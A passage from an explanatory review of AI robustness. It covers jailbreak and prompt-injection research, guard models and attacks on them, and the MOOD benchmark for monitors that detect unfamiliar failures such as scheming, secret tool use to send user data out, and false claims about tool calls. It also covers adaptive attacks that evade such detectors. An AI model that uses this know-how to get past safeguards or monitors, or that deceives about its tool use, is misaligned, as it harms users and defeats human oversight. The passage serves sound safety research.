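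Self-play is unlikely to be the only cause. Ju and colleagues' convolutional network learned from a million games between strong human players instead of from self-play, and its attack probability was still 70 percent. Large rings are probably rare in games between strong humans too, so a lack of variety in the training positions could explain both cases.

Training against more varied opponents might help. Tseng and colleagues propose methods that train a program against a population of strategies, or that aim directly for a strategy no opponent can exploit. One method of the second kind has worked in Stratego, a board game with even more possible games than Go. Nobody has yet shown that this method would remove KataGo's weakness.

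### How far the result carries over

Tseng and colleagues argue that if robustness is this hard to achieve in Go, it will probably be harder in messier settings. The argument is strongest against the hope that greater ability alone will remove such failures, because KataGo was already far better than any human when it made mistakes that amateurs avoid. The transformer program even became more vulnerable to the original adversary as it grew stronger during training.

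Go is also a harder test than some applications because one blunder can lose a whole game, and a Go program, unlike a language model, can't abstain when an input looks strange. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. If the vulnerability comes largely from narrow self-play, systems that learn from more varied data might not have the same kind of weakness, though they could have others.

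None of the adversaries won with its characteristic attack on boards smaller than 11 by 11. Wu considers 8-by-8 Go tentatively solved, meaning that KataGo can play it almost perfectly and leaves an attacker little to exploit. Tseng and colleagues do not expect machine-learning systems to come that close to perfection on complex real-world tasks, so this protection is unlikely to be available elsewhere.

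The adversaries in these experiments also trained against frozen copies of KataGo and could query its network as often as they liked. A company that runs its model on its own servers can limit queries, watch for repeated attempts and update the model while an attacker is still learning. Tseng and colleagues suggest studying defences of this kind but did not test any.

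## How well current language models and their safeguards hold

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests and add other safeguards around the models. For a few kinds of harm, these safeguards have become much harder to break since 2024. Their strength still varies greatly between models, and testers given enough time have usually broken them.

### Why safety training covers less than pretraining

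In the influential paper *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt attributed jailbreaks to two problems with training. First, refusal training covers a much narrower range of inputs than pretraining, so a model may understand an unusual request that it has not learned to refuse (mismatched generalisation). Second, developers train models both to follow instructions and to refuse, and an attacker can word a request so that the model follows instructions instead of refusing (competing objectives). Attacks based on these two ideas got GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 to answer every request in a set taken from the developers' safety tests.

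If this explanation is right, a more capable model can have new weaknesses, because it understands disguised requests that a weaker one could not. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a similar problem, in which an attacker and a capable model may be able to converse in a language or encoding that a weaker guard model doesn't understand.

Models can still comply far more often with unusual requests than with plain ones. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, asked a recent Chinese model for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. It complied with 0.3 percent of direct requests. Under a single reusable attack, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4 percent of requests.

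### Guard models built from written rules

Anthropic trains some of its guard models from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about what is allowed. The example rules for chemical weapons allow explanations of school chemistry but forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes both allowed and forbidden requests and replies (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). The developers then translate and paraphrase these examples and apply known jailbreak techniques to them.

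Developers use the examples to train two guard models. One checks the user's request. The other reads the reply as the main model writes it and estimates, after every token, how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the reply off. To cover a new threat, the developers change the rules and generate new examples.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on most requests in a domain. Attackers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, though some people extracted some harmful information. The researchers traced one apparent success to a software error that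 let through up to 128 tokens after a guard model had raised the alarm.

The prototype also refused far more requests than later versions did. The researchers then trained a more practical version, which blocked over 95 percent of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14 percent for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. The thousands of hours of human testing were on the prototype, not on this version with the low refusal rate.

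*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how later attackers got past this design. Some scattered a harmful request through harmless material. Others had the model disguise its reply so that a guard model reading only the reply did not flag it. Such attacks often make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74 percent to 32 percent under one attack and 49 percent under another. The researchers worried that attackers would find versions that impair the model less.

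They replaced the two guard models with one that reads the reply together with the request. The new model took 50 percent more compute to run, so they added a lighter first check that passes only suspicious exchanges to it. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the main model's internal activations. The probe needs almost no extra compute because the main model has already produced those activations.

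| Version | Computing cost (original design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found by testers | Refusals in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| One guard model for request and reply | 150 | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.038% |
| Cheap first check added | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.036% |
| Probe as first check | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.050% |

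Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found one serious weakness, after 30 hours of work. A serious weakness is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. No tester found a universal jailbreak.

The fall in cost is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. At the original design's rate, 198,000 queries would reveal between three and four serious weaknesses on average. Even if the rate had not changed, there would be about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. Paid volunteers are also not the strongest attackers. Experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools and a great deal of effort to find universal jailbreaks for the version in the third row.

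The final version refused about one request in 2,000 when the researchers ran it silently on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. That figure includes any real attacks, so wrongful refusals were rarer. They are probably spread unevenly across users, because in an earlier comparison the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other guard models did. A biologist may therefore get far more refusals than the average user.

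These results cover a narrow group of weapons-related harms for which Anthropic wrote detailed rules. The results don't show whether guard models catch kinds of failure absent from their training.

### How much effort it takes to break a safeguard

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, works with developers to test their models before and after release. By December 2025, it had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. The jailbroken models answered nearly as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards. Since testers keep finding jailbreaks, the institute measures how long it takes to find them.

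The institute's experts needed 10 minutes to break one leading model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than 7 hours to break those of another model released six months later. The institute attributes the increase to extra layers of protection, including safety training, guard models and faster repair of known jailbreaks. It expects novices to take far longer.

Progress on other harms has been slower. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, described in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* a model that took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The latest models from different companies took between 30 minutes and 5 hours to break. Models with public weights were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones, because an attacker can remove the refusal training and switch off any guard model.

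Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". One reason is that it measures how long an attack takes to discover, and only the first attacker has to discover it. The 10-minute result used a vulnerability that was already public, while the 7-hour result required the experts to invent a new attack. Once someone publishes an attack, later attackers need very little time unless the developer fixes the vulnerability. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attacks on the new model succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time.

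*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates the cost of finding reliable jailbreaks that make four leading models help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026, jailbreaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000.

That figure applies to FAR.AI's own methods, and other attackers may know cheaper ones. A month earlier, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported a jailbreak of the same Claude model. The two reports do not necessarily conflict, because a jailbreak can work on some requests without being universal, and developers may block it once they learn of it.

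The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the security company Gray Swan, reports that 1.4 percent of attempts to get help with chemical weapons and 2.9 percent of attempts involving biological weapons succeeded against GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. For Gemini 4 Neon, released the same month, the rates were 5.7 and 6.2 percent. If attempts were independent, an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 tries on GPT-6.2 Astra and 12 on Gemini 4 Neon.

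Gray Swan's public contest in late November covered a wider set of models. About a quarter of its 4,508 participants broke at least one model, and 2.8 percent of 5.7 million attempts succeeded. Success rates for individual models ranged from 0.3 to 11.4 percent. These figures count single breaks, so they are not directly comparable with the hours or dollars needed for a universal jailbreak.

None of these measures shows how much harm a successful attack could do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a severity scale modelled on the one used for software vulnerabilities. It would grade a jailbreak by what the attacker gains, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). Refusal rates also don't show whether a model still answers harmless requests, so *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis,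 2026) introduces an index that scores models on answering these as well as on refusing harmful ones under common attacks.

Safeguards that only delay attackers can still be useful. The UK AI Security Institute argues that as the cost of building a model with a given ability falls, someone will eventually release one without safeguards. Strong safeguards on the leading models give society more time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available.

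### Prompt injection

Unlike a jailbreak, which comes from the user, a prompt injection comes from a third party, so the user may be attacked without doing anything wrong or noticing. In 2025, researchers showed that EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, could let an outsider steal data without any action by the user.

The best current models resist most test attacks of this kind. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI published in October. GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99 percent against direct injections but 97.13 percent against indirect ones, which arrive in outside material. About one in 35 indirect attacks therefore succeeded, a serious rate for an agent that reads hundreds of untrusted pages a day if many of them are hostile.

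When no attack succeeds in a test, the test may simply have been too easy. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of Auto Mode, a setting in its coding agent Claude Code that has an automatic safety check, instead of the user, decide whether the agent may carry out an action. An outside firm ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a targeted attack that worked roughly 60 to 80 percent of the time on a small sample.

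Even if the firm's 720 runs had been independent, they would have shown only that the success rate on attacks like those was probably below about 0.4 percent. Rehberger's attack was of a different kind. Rehberger arranged the agent's environment so that its own reasonable-looking steps led to the attacker's goal. Because the attack never told the agent to do anything harmful, a filter that looks for hostile instructions would have found none.

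The security company PromptArmor reports in *FrontierBreach* that its test of long office tasks is the only known benchmark on which any attack succeeds against Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding them, but a single successful attack is enough to show that the other benchmarks missed a weakness.

OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, will probably never be fully solved. Prompt injection is hard to prevent because a language model reads its instructions and its data as one stream of tokens. Training can teach the model to give some text less authority, but no fixed barrier stops it from following text in a document as a command. Adaptive attacks have broken many defences that rely on the model or a filter to recognise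 injections, including most of those that Nasr and colleagues tested.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Another approach is to accept that some injections will succeed and to limit what they can do. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's actions.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a supplier's latest invoice and send it to the company's accountant. CaMeL handles the task in three steps:

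1. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: search the inbox, extract the invoice, look up the accountant's address, send the file.
2. A second model reads the emails and extracts the information the program needs. It has no tools, so an instruction hidden in an email cannot make it send anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from. Before each action, it checks a security policy, which might forbid sending an invoice to an address taken from an outsider's email without the user's approval.

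A malicious email can still make the second model extract the wrong invoice, but it cannot add a step to the program or override the policy. This protection works even if neither model recognises the attack, provided the policies and software are correct.

CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark with these guarantees, while the same kind of agent without them completed 84 percent. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens. Performance drops most on tasks where the right plan depends on what the agent reads, such as when a user asks it to do whatever an email says. Someone also has to write the policies, and users who must approve many actions may start approving them without looking. The design also doesn't prevent some harms, such as a hostile web page causing a false summary, because writing a summary requires no forbidden action.

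Looser limits are easier to add to existing agents but allow more attacks. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) tests defences for agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. One defence allows only the tool calls on a list fixed for each session and checks that nobody has altered them. This takes less than a tenth of a millisecond per call. Another runs the agent's code in an isolated environment. Across 847 scenarios, the full set of defences cut the average attack success rate from 53.7 to 12.4 percent.

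Isolation could also have limited the damage from an attack like Rehberger's, in which the agent ran the attacker's code without receiving a hostile instruction. But limiting an agent's actions does little to stop jailbreaks that seek dangerous information, because the reply itself is harmful.

### Whether larger models will solve the problem

FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argued against the expectation, once held by many researchers, that more capable systems would also be more robust. FAR.AI knew of no machine-learning system doing a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. Attacks had succeeded against KataGo despite its superhuman play at Go, and against language models despite their generality. Robust image classifiers also tended to be less accurate on ordinary images, so the most capable system at any time might be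 one whose developer had not traded accuracy for robustness.

The essay also gave reasons for hope. Pretraining makes image classifiers more robust, and many failures may occur simply because current systems aren't capable enough, a problem that better systems will fix. The essay counted robustness as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. By that modest standard, its subjective estimates were a 20 percent chance of a solution before AI transforms the world, 45 percent afterwards and 35 percent never.

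FAR.AI was especially worried about AI systems that train or check other AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a language model's outputs, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The language model then trains to get high scores from the reward model. Training therefore pushes the language model towards bad outputs that the reward model scores highly, much as an attacker would search for them.

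Critics replied that poor robustness in this setting amounts to poor sample efficiency, meaning that the system needs more human examples to learn what people want. If people keep judging the language model's latest outputs, they will notice the exploit and rate it poorly, and the reward model will learn from those ratings. The reward model only has to be right about the outputs that the language model currently produces. Since larger models have generally learned from fewer examples, the problem should shrink with scale.

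Defenders of the essay accepted much of this but doubted that people could correct exploits fast enough. If each exploit needs its own correction, the number of human judgements needed could grow enormously. The problem would be worst when a model is learning to exceed human ability, because it then needs long training and people find its outputs harder to judge.

The critics' argument seems strong for training, where the developer sees the outputs and can correct them before release. It is much weaker for a deployed model, because an outsider can choose inputs unlike anything in training, and one success may do harm before anyone can correct the output.

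Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested how size affects robustness in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025) by attacking language models ranging from millions to more than ten billion parameters. Without safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, as the critics' argument predicts. However, they needed more computing power in total, because each example took more computation to process.

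At every model size studied, attackers gained more from extra computing power than defenders did. The trend suggested that defenders of much larger models might eventually gain the advantage, but only if developers continued adversarial training as models grew.

In data from a public attack competition, the UK AI Security Institute found that commercial models' scores on a science benchmark explained only about 10 percent of the variation in their robustness (*R*² = 0.097). Davies says more capable models did slightly better, but the large gains came from companies' deliberate investment in safeguards.

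In July 2026, F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security company, found that the latest flagship models performed similarly on average, scoring between about 38 and 53 percent, but their scores on its security index ranged from 93 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 16 for Grok 4.3. A month later, Claude Fable 5 entered the rankings at the top for both security and capability (F5 Labs, *Capability is closing the open-closed gap*, 2026). A highly capable model can therefore be among the most robust, though such comparisons cannot show how much of its robustness comes from its ability and how much from its developer's safety work.

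A developer can also use more computing power when the model answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), using o1-preview and o1-mini, which reason before replying. They did not train the models against the attacks, but for many kinds of attack, the success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer.

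Longer reasoning helped least when the rules themselves were unclear. If a policy allows some discussion of a dangerous subject, an attacker can look for wording that makes a harmful request seem permitted, and more reasoning may not reveal the problem. Attackers could also target the reasoning itself, by getting the model to do less of it or to waste it. Longer reasoning resembles deeper search in Go, which made KataGo harder to beat without removing its weakness.

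## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and declining to act

A system can avoid some failures by abstaining on unfamiliar inputs, even when it doesn't recognise the danger. Feng and colleagues propose running two checks on every conversation with a language model. A guard model checks whether the conversation is safe, and an OOD detector checks whether it is familiar. If either check fails, the system blocks the reply or sends the conversation to the developer for review.

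In their example, calls to outside tools always succeed in the guard model's training conversations, and all of these conversations are labeled "safe". In deployment, a call to a to-do list fails, but the assistant tells the user that it worked. The guard model passes the conversation because it has learned that tool calls are safe. The out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flags it because the error is unlike anything in training.

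The developer did not have to foresee this kind of lie. But a detector helps only when failures look unfamiliar, and an attacker who knows about it can search for failures that look familiar.

### What the detectors measure

A detector gives each input a score and flags the input if the score crosses a threshold. The simplest score for a classifier is its largest softmax probability, with low values flagged. This takes almost no extra computation, but ReLU classifiers can assign a probability close to 1 to a class even when the input is very far from their training data. A common variant, the energy score, uses the logits of all the classes instead of only the largest probability.

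Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of *n* tokens *t*<sub>1</sub> to *t*<sub>*n*</sub>, it is

exp(−(1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log *p*(*t*<sub>*i*</sub> | *t*<sub>1</sub>, …, *t*<sub>*i*−1</sub>)).

Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on safe conversations so that high perplexity would indicate a conversation unlike those. Perplexity averages over the whole text, so a short anomaly has little effect. If the model gives each token in a 200-token text a probability of 1 in 5, the perplexity is 5. Lowering the probability of ten of those tokens to 1 in 1,000 raises the perplexity only to about 6.5.

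The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a model's internal activations are. If *h*(*x*) is the vector of activations for input *x*, and the activations on training data have mean *μ* and covariance matrix *Σ*, the distance is

*D*(*x*) = √((*h*(*x*) − *μ*)<sup>T</sup> *Σ*<sup>−1</sup> (*h*(*x*) − *μ*)).

The covariance matrix adjusts for how much the activations normally vary. Suppose two uncorrelated activations have standard deviations of 10 and 1. An input 5 units above the mean on the first activation has a distance of 0.5, while one 5 units above the mean on the second has a distance of 5. For image classifiers, researchers usually compute a separate mean for each class and use the distance to the nearest one.

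Ensemble disagreement requires several models trained for the same task. They should agree on familiar inputs, where the training data determine the answer, and may disagree elsewhere. Feng and colleagues trained five guard models and used the highest of their scores, so a high score from one model could be enough to flag a conversation.

Some researchers would flag inputs for unfamiliarity alone. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) built a language-model safeguard from about 40,000 safe examples and no harmful ones. It flags text whose meaning, as represented by three other models, is far from that of the safe examples. When set to catch 95 percent of the harmful texts in one hate-speech benchmark, it wrongly flagged 2 percent of safe prompts, compared with 75 percent for the best alternative. However, the safe and harmful texts came from different collections,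 so the method could score well by telling the collections apart. Its 75 percent reduction in wrongful refusals on a separate benchmark of such refusals is better evidence.

Ganguly and colleagues argue that adversarial prompts must depart from typical language. Requests written in code do, but Hu and colleagues found that putting a harmful request into the past tense, which is still ordinary language, can also work.

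### The MOOD benchmark

A fair test of OOD detection needs failures that are absent from the monitors' training data. Developers have already trained existing guard models on a vast range of known failures, and they would soon train the next models on any new ones that researchers found. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own monitors on a restricted dataset and held out several known kinds of failure for testing. They call the benchmark MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution. They trained the guard models on about 85,000 conversations labeled safe or unsafe.

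Four of the seven held-out failure types involve unusual prompts: jailbreaks, false claims about tools (such as saying a failed call succeeded), secret use of tools (such as emailing a user's data to someone else), and insecure code. The other three begin with ordinary prompts but have unusual replies. In "scheming", the assistant's written reasoning reveals a harmful aim and a plan to hide it. In "extreme sycophancy", the assistant flatters the user lavishly instead of answering truthfully. In "controlling", it subtly pushes the user towards harmful choices.

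The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1 percent of safe conversations from the same distribution as the training data. They then measured recall, the share of unsafe conversations that the monitor flagged. To combine a guard model with a detector, they added the two scores:

*S*(*x*) = *S*<sub>guard</sub>(*x*) + *λ* *S*<sub>OOD</sub>(*x*)

They chose the largest weight *λ* that did not reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, so they did not use the held-out failures for tuning. The table shows the recall of monitors built from Gemma 2 9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters.

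| Type of failure | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With Mahalanobis distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Secret use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
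| Controlling | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

Adding both detectors raised the average from 39 to 46 percent (Feng and colleagues round this to 45 in their summary). But that average includes the familiar unsafe conversations. On the seven held-out types alone, the average rose from 31 to 39 percent, so the best combination still missed about three in five of the failures it was meant to catch. It missed nearly all the insecure code and both kinds of deception about tools. The ensemble of five guard models did slightly worse than a single one because the five gave very similar scores.

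The gain also depends on the threshold. When the researchers set it to allow false alarms on only 0.5 percent of familiar safe conversations, adding both detectors raised average recall by less than 2 points.

The detectors helped with different failures. Perplexity worked well on sycophancy, where flattering words run through the whole reply, and poorly on tool deception, where only a few tokens are odd. The Mahalanobis detector gave the largest relative gains on conversations whose activations were far from those of the training conversations. However, a guard model's activations for a new failure may be close to those for a familiar conversation if the difference did not matter in training.

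Feng and colleagues also compared adding detectors with using a larger guard model. With both detectors, a monitor built from the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had an average recall of 36.7 percent, while a guard model built from the 32-billion-parameter version had 36.0 percent on its own. Among the Gemma models, however, the smallest monitor with both detectors reached 34.8 percent, and the largest guard model alone reached 40.4 percent. Detectors require little extra compute, but they do not reliably replace a larger model.

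More varied training data helped with some failures. Also training a Gemma 2 9B guard model on the other six held-out types raised its recall on scheming from 37 to 82 percent, but recall on insecure code reached only 2 percent.

No attacker was optimising against the monitors in any of these tests. The jailbreaks came from known methods and the test conversations stayed fixed, so the results show how well the monitors catch failures that nobody designed to evade them.

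To measure false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar text, the researchers translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. With perplexity added it flagged 10.9 percent, and with the Mahalanobis detector added it flagged 98.4 percent. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the detector's training data reduced the latter figure to 7.6 percent without lowering average recall. Developers can fix a false alarm with a few examples once they know about it, but they would have to do so for each kind of harmless but unfamiliar text.

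### When the attacker knows about the detector

An attacker who can compute a detector's score can include it in the search for a failing input. Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020), in *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, looked for images *x* that minimise

*λ* *D*(*x*) + *L*(*f*(*x*), *T*).

Here *D* is the detector's measure of unfamiliarity, and *L* is the classifier's loss on the attacker's target label *T*. Minimising the sum makes an image look familiar to the detector while pushing the classifier towards that label.

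Sehwag and colleagues found in 2019 that out-of-distribution detectors were not robust to attacks starting from unfamiliar images. Against five classifier defences, such attacks produced the attacker's chosen label up to four times as often as attacks starting from familiar images.

The later evaluation tested six detectors, most of them with classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The researchers set each detector to accept 95 percent of familiar pictures. Some detectors did badly even without an attacker. The Mahalanobis detector wrongly accepted 7 to 11 percent of unfamiliar pictures from three standard collections, but 77 percent of a more varied set from the internet. In the attacks, the attacker could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. The table gives results for three detectors on ImageNet pictures. An attack succeeds if the detector accepts the picture and the classifier gives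 it the label the attacker chose.

| Detector | Unaltered pictures wrongly accepted | Successful attacks | Unaltered pictures wrongly accepted after adversarial training | Successful attacks after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN (adjusted softmax confidence) | 24.7% | 100% | 72.8% | 20.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 7.3% | 87.1% | 46.0% | 41.0% |
| Outlier Exposure (training to be unsure about unrelated pictures) | 31.1% | 100% | 68.6% | 32.5% |

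Adversarial training of the classifier made attacks harder, but it made the detectors much worse at detecting unfamiliar pictures when there was no attack. Song and colleagues found that the retrained classifier's internal features separated familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones less clearly.

Tiny changes to a picture can defeat a good detector. In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) tested a combination of Outlier Exposure and ODIN that wrongly accepted only 4 percent of unfamiliar pictures. When they changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range, it accepted 99 percent. Their own method trains the classifier on adversarially altered versions of both familiar and unrelated pictures. Combined with ODIN, it accepted 42 percent of unfamiliar pictures under the same attack, and 78 percent when the limit was 4/255.

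OOD detectors also offer little protection against ordinary small-perturbation attacks. Chen and colleagues altered familiar pictures to fool the classifier, without trying to fool the detectors. Detectors that wrongly flag 5 percent of normal pictures flagged only 4 to 13 percent of the altered ones. The researchers consider this correct, since a slightly altered picture of a cat still belongs to the training distribution.

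Recent work has improved the detectors, but adaptive attacks still usually succeed. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) scores 25 noisy copies of each picture and takes the median, with a bonus for scores that vary little. Under the paper's strongest attack on CIFAR-10, the best version accepted 82 percent of unfamiliar pictures, compared with nearly 100 percent for the same detector without this method. More noise makes the method harder to attack but worse at detecting unfamiliar pictures that have not been altered. With one underlying detector, raising the noise from the lowest to the highest setting increased the share of these pictures it accepted from 32 to 82 percent.

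Training a detector against adaptive attacks works better than adding a fixed score. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked four standard detectors directly, 97 to 100 percent of successful attacks on the classifier also got past the detector. Their own detector let through just over half of such attacks when they were of the kind used in its training. In one CIFAR-10 test, removing the adaptive training raised that share from 54 to nearly 100 percent. By contrast, attacks designed for *TriScore* (2026), a detector that combines three signals, left 86 to 99 percent of pictures both misclassified and undetected, depending on the classifier.

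Most of these attacks make small changes. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered CIFAR-10 pictures heavily while keeping the classifier's original answer, which produced something closer to far OOD inputs. In a small test, five people recognised only about 9 percent of pictures altered to this degree. The classifier still gave the original label with almost complete confidence, so softmax and energy detectors flagged none of them.

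The Mahalanobis detector at first flagged all of the altered pictures. Borji then changed the attack to include a small penalty for Mahalanobis distance, and the detector flagged none, although the pictures were just as heavily altered. The attack also evaded a second detector fitted to different data, so the attacker did not need to know the exact detector. An input's pixels can evidently be very far from the training data while its activations remain familiar, which is a basic problem for any detector that relies on the model's own features.

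All these attacks are on images, where an attacker can adjust each pixel slightly to improve the score. Text does not allow such smooth changes, so evading a text detector may be harder. Still, Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks beat separate filter models for text most of the time, and nothing in the MOOD results suggests that OOD detectors would do better. Some methods provably abstain in restricted cases, but none of the detectors above has such a guarantee for arbitrary inputs.

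### What abstaining costs

Even a low false-alarm rate creates a lot of work when failures are rare. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, and 100 contain failures like those held out in MOOD. A monitor that flags 1 percent of safe conversations would raise about 10,000 false alarms. With both detectors, it would catch about 39 of the 100 failures, so about one in 260 flagged conversations would contain a failure. The guard model alone would catch about 31 with the same number of false alarms.

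That calculation assumes that all the safe conversations resemble the training data. Real users bring new languages, software and subjects, and a sensitive detector might flag almost everything from some of these users, as the Mahalanobis detector did with Swahili. The people whose requests are least like the training data would then get the worst service. Perplexity may be a better compromise for such users. When added to the guard model, it gave an average recall of 43.1 percent, compared with 44.8 percent for the Mahalanobis detector, and about a ninth as many false alarms on Swahili.

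Feng and colleagues suggest that developers check the flagged conversations and add the harmless ones to the training data. This requires reviewers who can understand unfamiliar material, including languages that the rest of the team may not read. A reviewer who mistakes a new kind of attack for a harmless conversation would teach the detector to accept it.

An attacker may want the system to abstain. Both Chen and colleagues and Stoica and colleagues describe attacks that make familiar pictures look unfamiliar. If a system stops or calls a person whenever it detects an unfamiliar input, such attacks could interrupt the service or overwhelm the reviewers.

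Abstaining is safest when doing nothing is harmless, as when a chatbot declines to answer a question that can wait. It can be dangerous in the middle of a task. A car that stops steering on a motorway is still at risk, and an agent that halts after deleting the old copy of a database but before saving the new one may do more damage than one that carries on. Designers of such systems have to plan a safe way to stop for each task. MOOD measures only whether a monitor flags a conversation, so its results do not show how much harm an interruption would cause or prevent.

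A late warning may also be useless. In one MOOD conversation, the user asks whether 17 is a prime number, and the assistant emails the user's data to someone else before answering. A monitor that reads only the finished conversation cannot stop the email. Ganguly and colleagues' safeguard can check a reply every 20 tokens while the model is writing it, adding less than 6 percent to computing time. For an agent, the check would have to run before each action that the system cannot undo.

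## What can be guaranteed against arbitrary inputs

Heuristic detectors have no guarantee against an attacker who can submit any input, but learning theorists have proved such guarantees for simple classifiers. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved the first such guarantee that places no limit on the test inputs.

Guaranteeing accuracy on arbitrary inputs seems impossible for two reasons. First, the training data may not determine the right label for an input far from it. Lung scans taken before 2019, for example, contain no information about damage from COVID-19. Second, an adversary who finds a single error can repeat it without limit.

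Abstaining deals with inputs whose labels the training data do not settle, but it isn't enough against repetition. A repeated input may look normal on its own, so a classifier that judges inputs one by one would accept every copy. The repetition can be detected only by looking at many inputs together, so Goldwasser and colleagues let the classifier examine a batch of unlabeled test inputs before it decides which to answer. Some systems already work in batches, and others could run the check afterwards. For instance, an image filter could answer at once and look for suspicious clusters once a day.

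### PQ learning

PQ learning takes its name from two distributions. *P* produces the training inputs, and *Q* produces the test inputs and may be anything at all. The learner receives labeled examples from *P* and unlabeled inputs from *Q*. It outputs a classifier *h* and a set *S* of inputs that it will answer, and it abstains on everything else. If *f* is the true labelling rule, the two quantities that matter are

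rej<sub>*P*</sub> = Pr<sub>*x*∼*P*</sub>[*x* ∉ *S*]

err<sub>*Q*</sub> = Pr<sub>*x*∼*Q*</sub>[*x* ∈ *S* and *h*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)].

These are the share of training-like inputs that the learner rejects and the share of test inputs that it accepts and gets wrong. For any *P* and *Q*, a PQ learner must achieve

rej<sub>*P*</sub> + err<sub>*Q*</sub> ≤ *ε*

with probability at least 1 − *δ*. A learner that always abstained would make no errors but would reject all of *P*, so it would fail.

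The definition sets no limit on rejections under *Q*, because if every test input is unlike the training data, rejecting them all may be the only safe choice. The most one can say in general is that

rej<sub>*Q*</sub> ≤ rej<sub>*P*</sub> + TV(*P*, *Q*).

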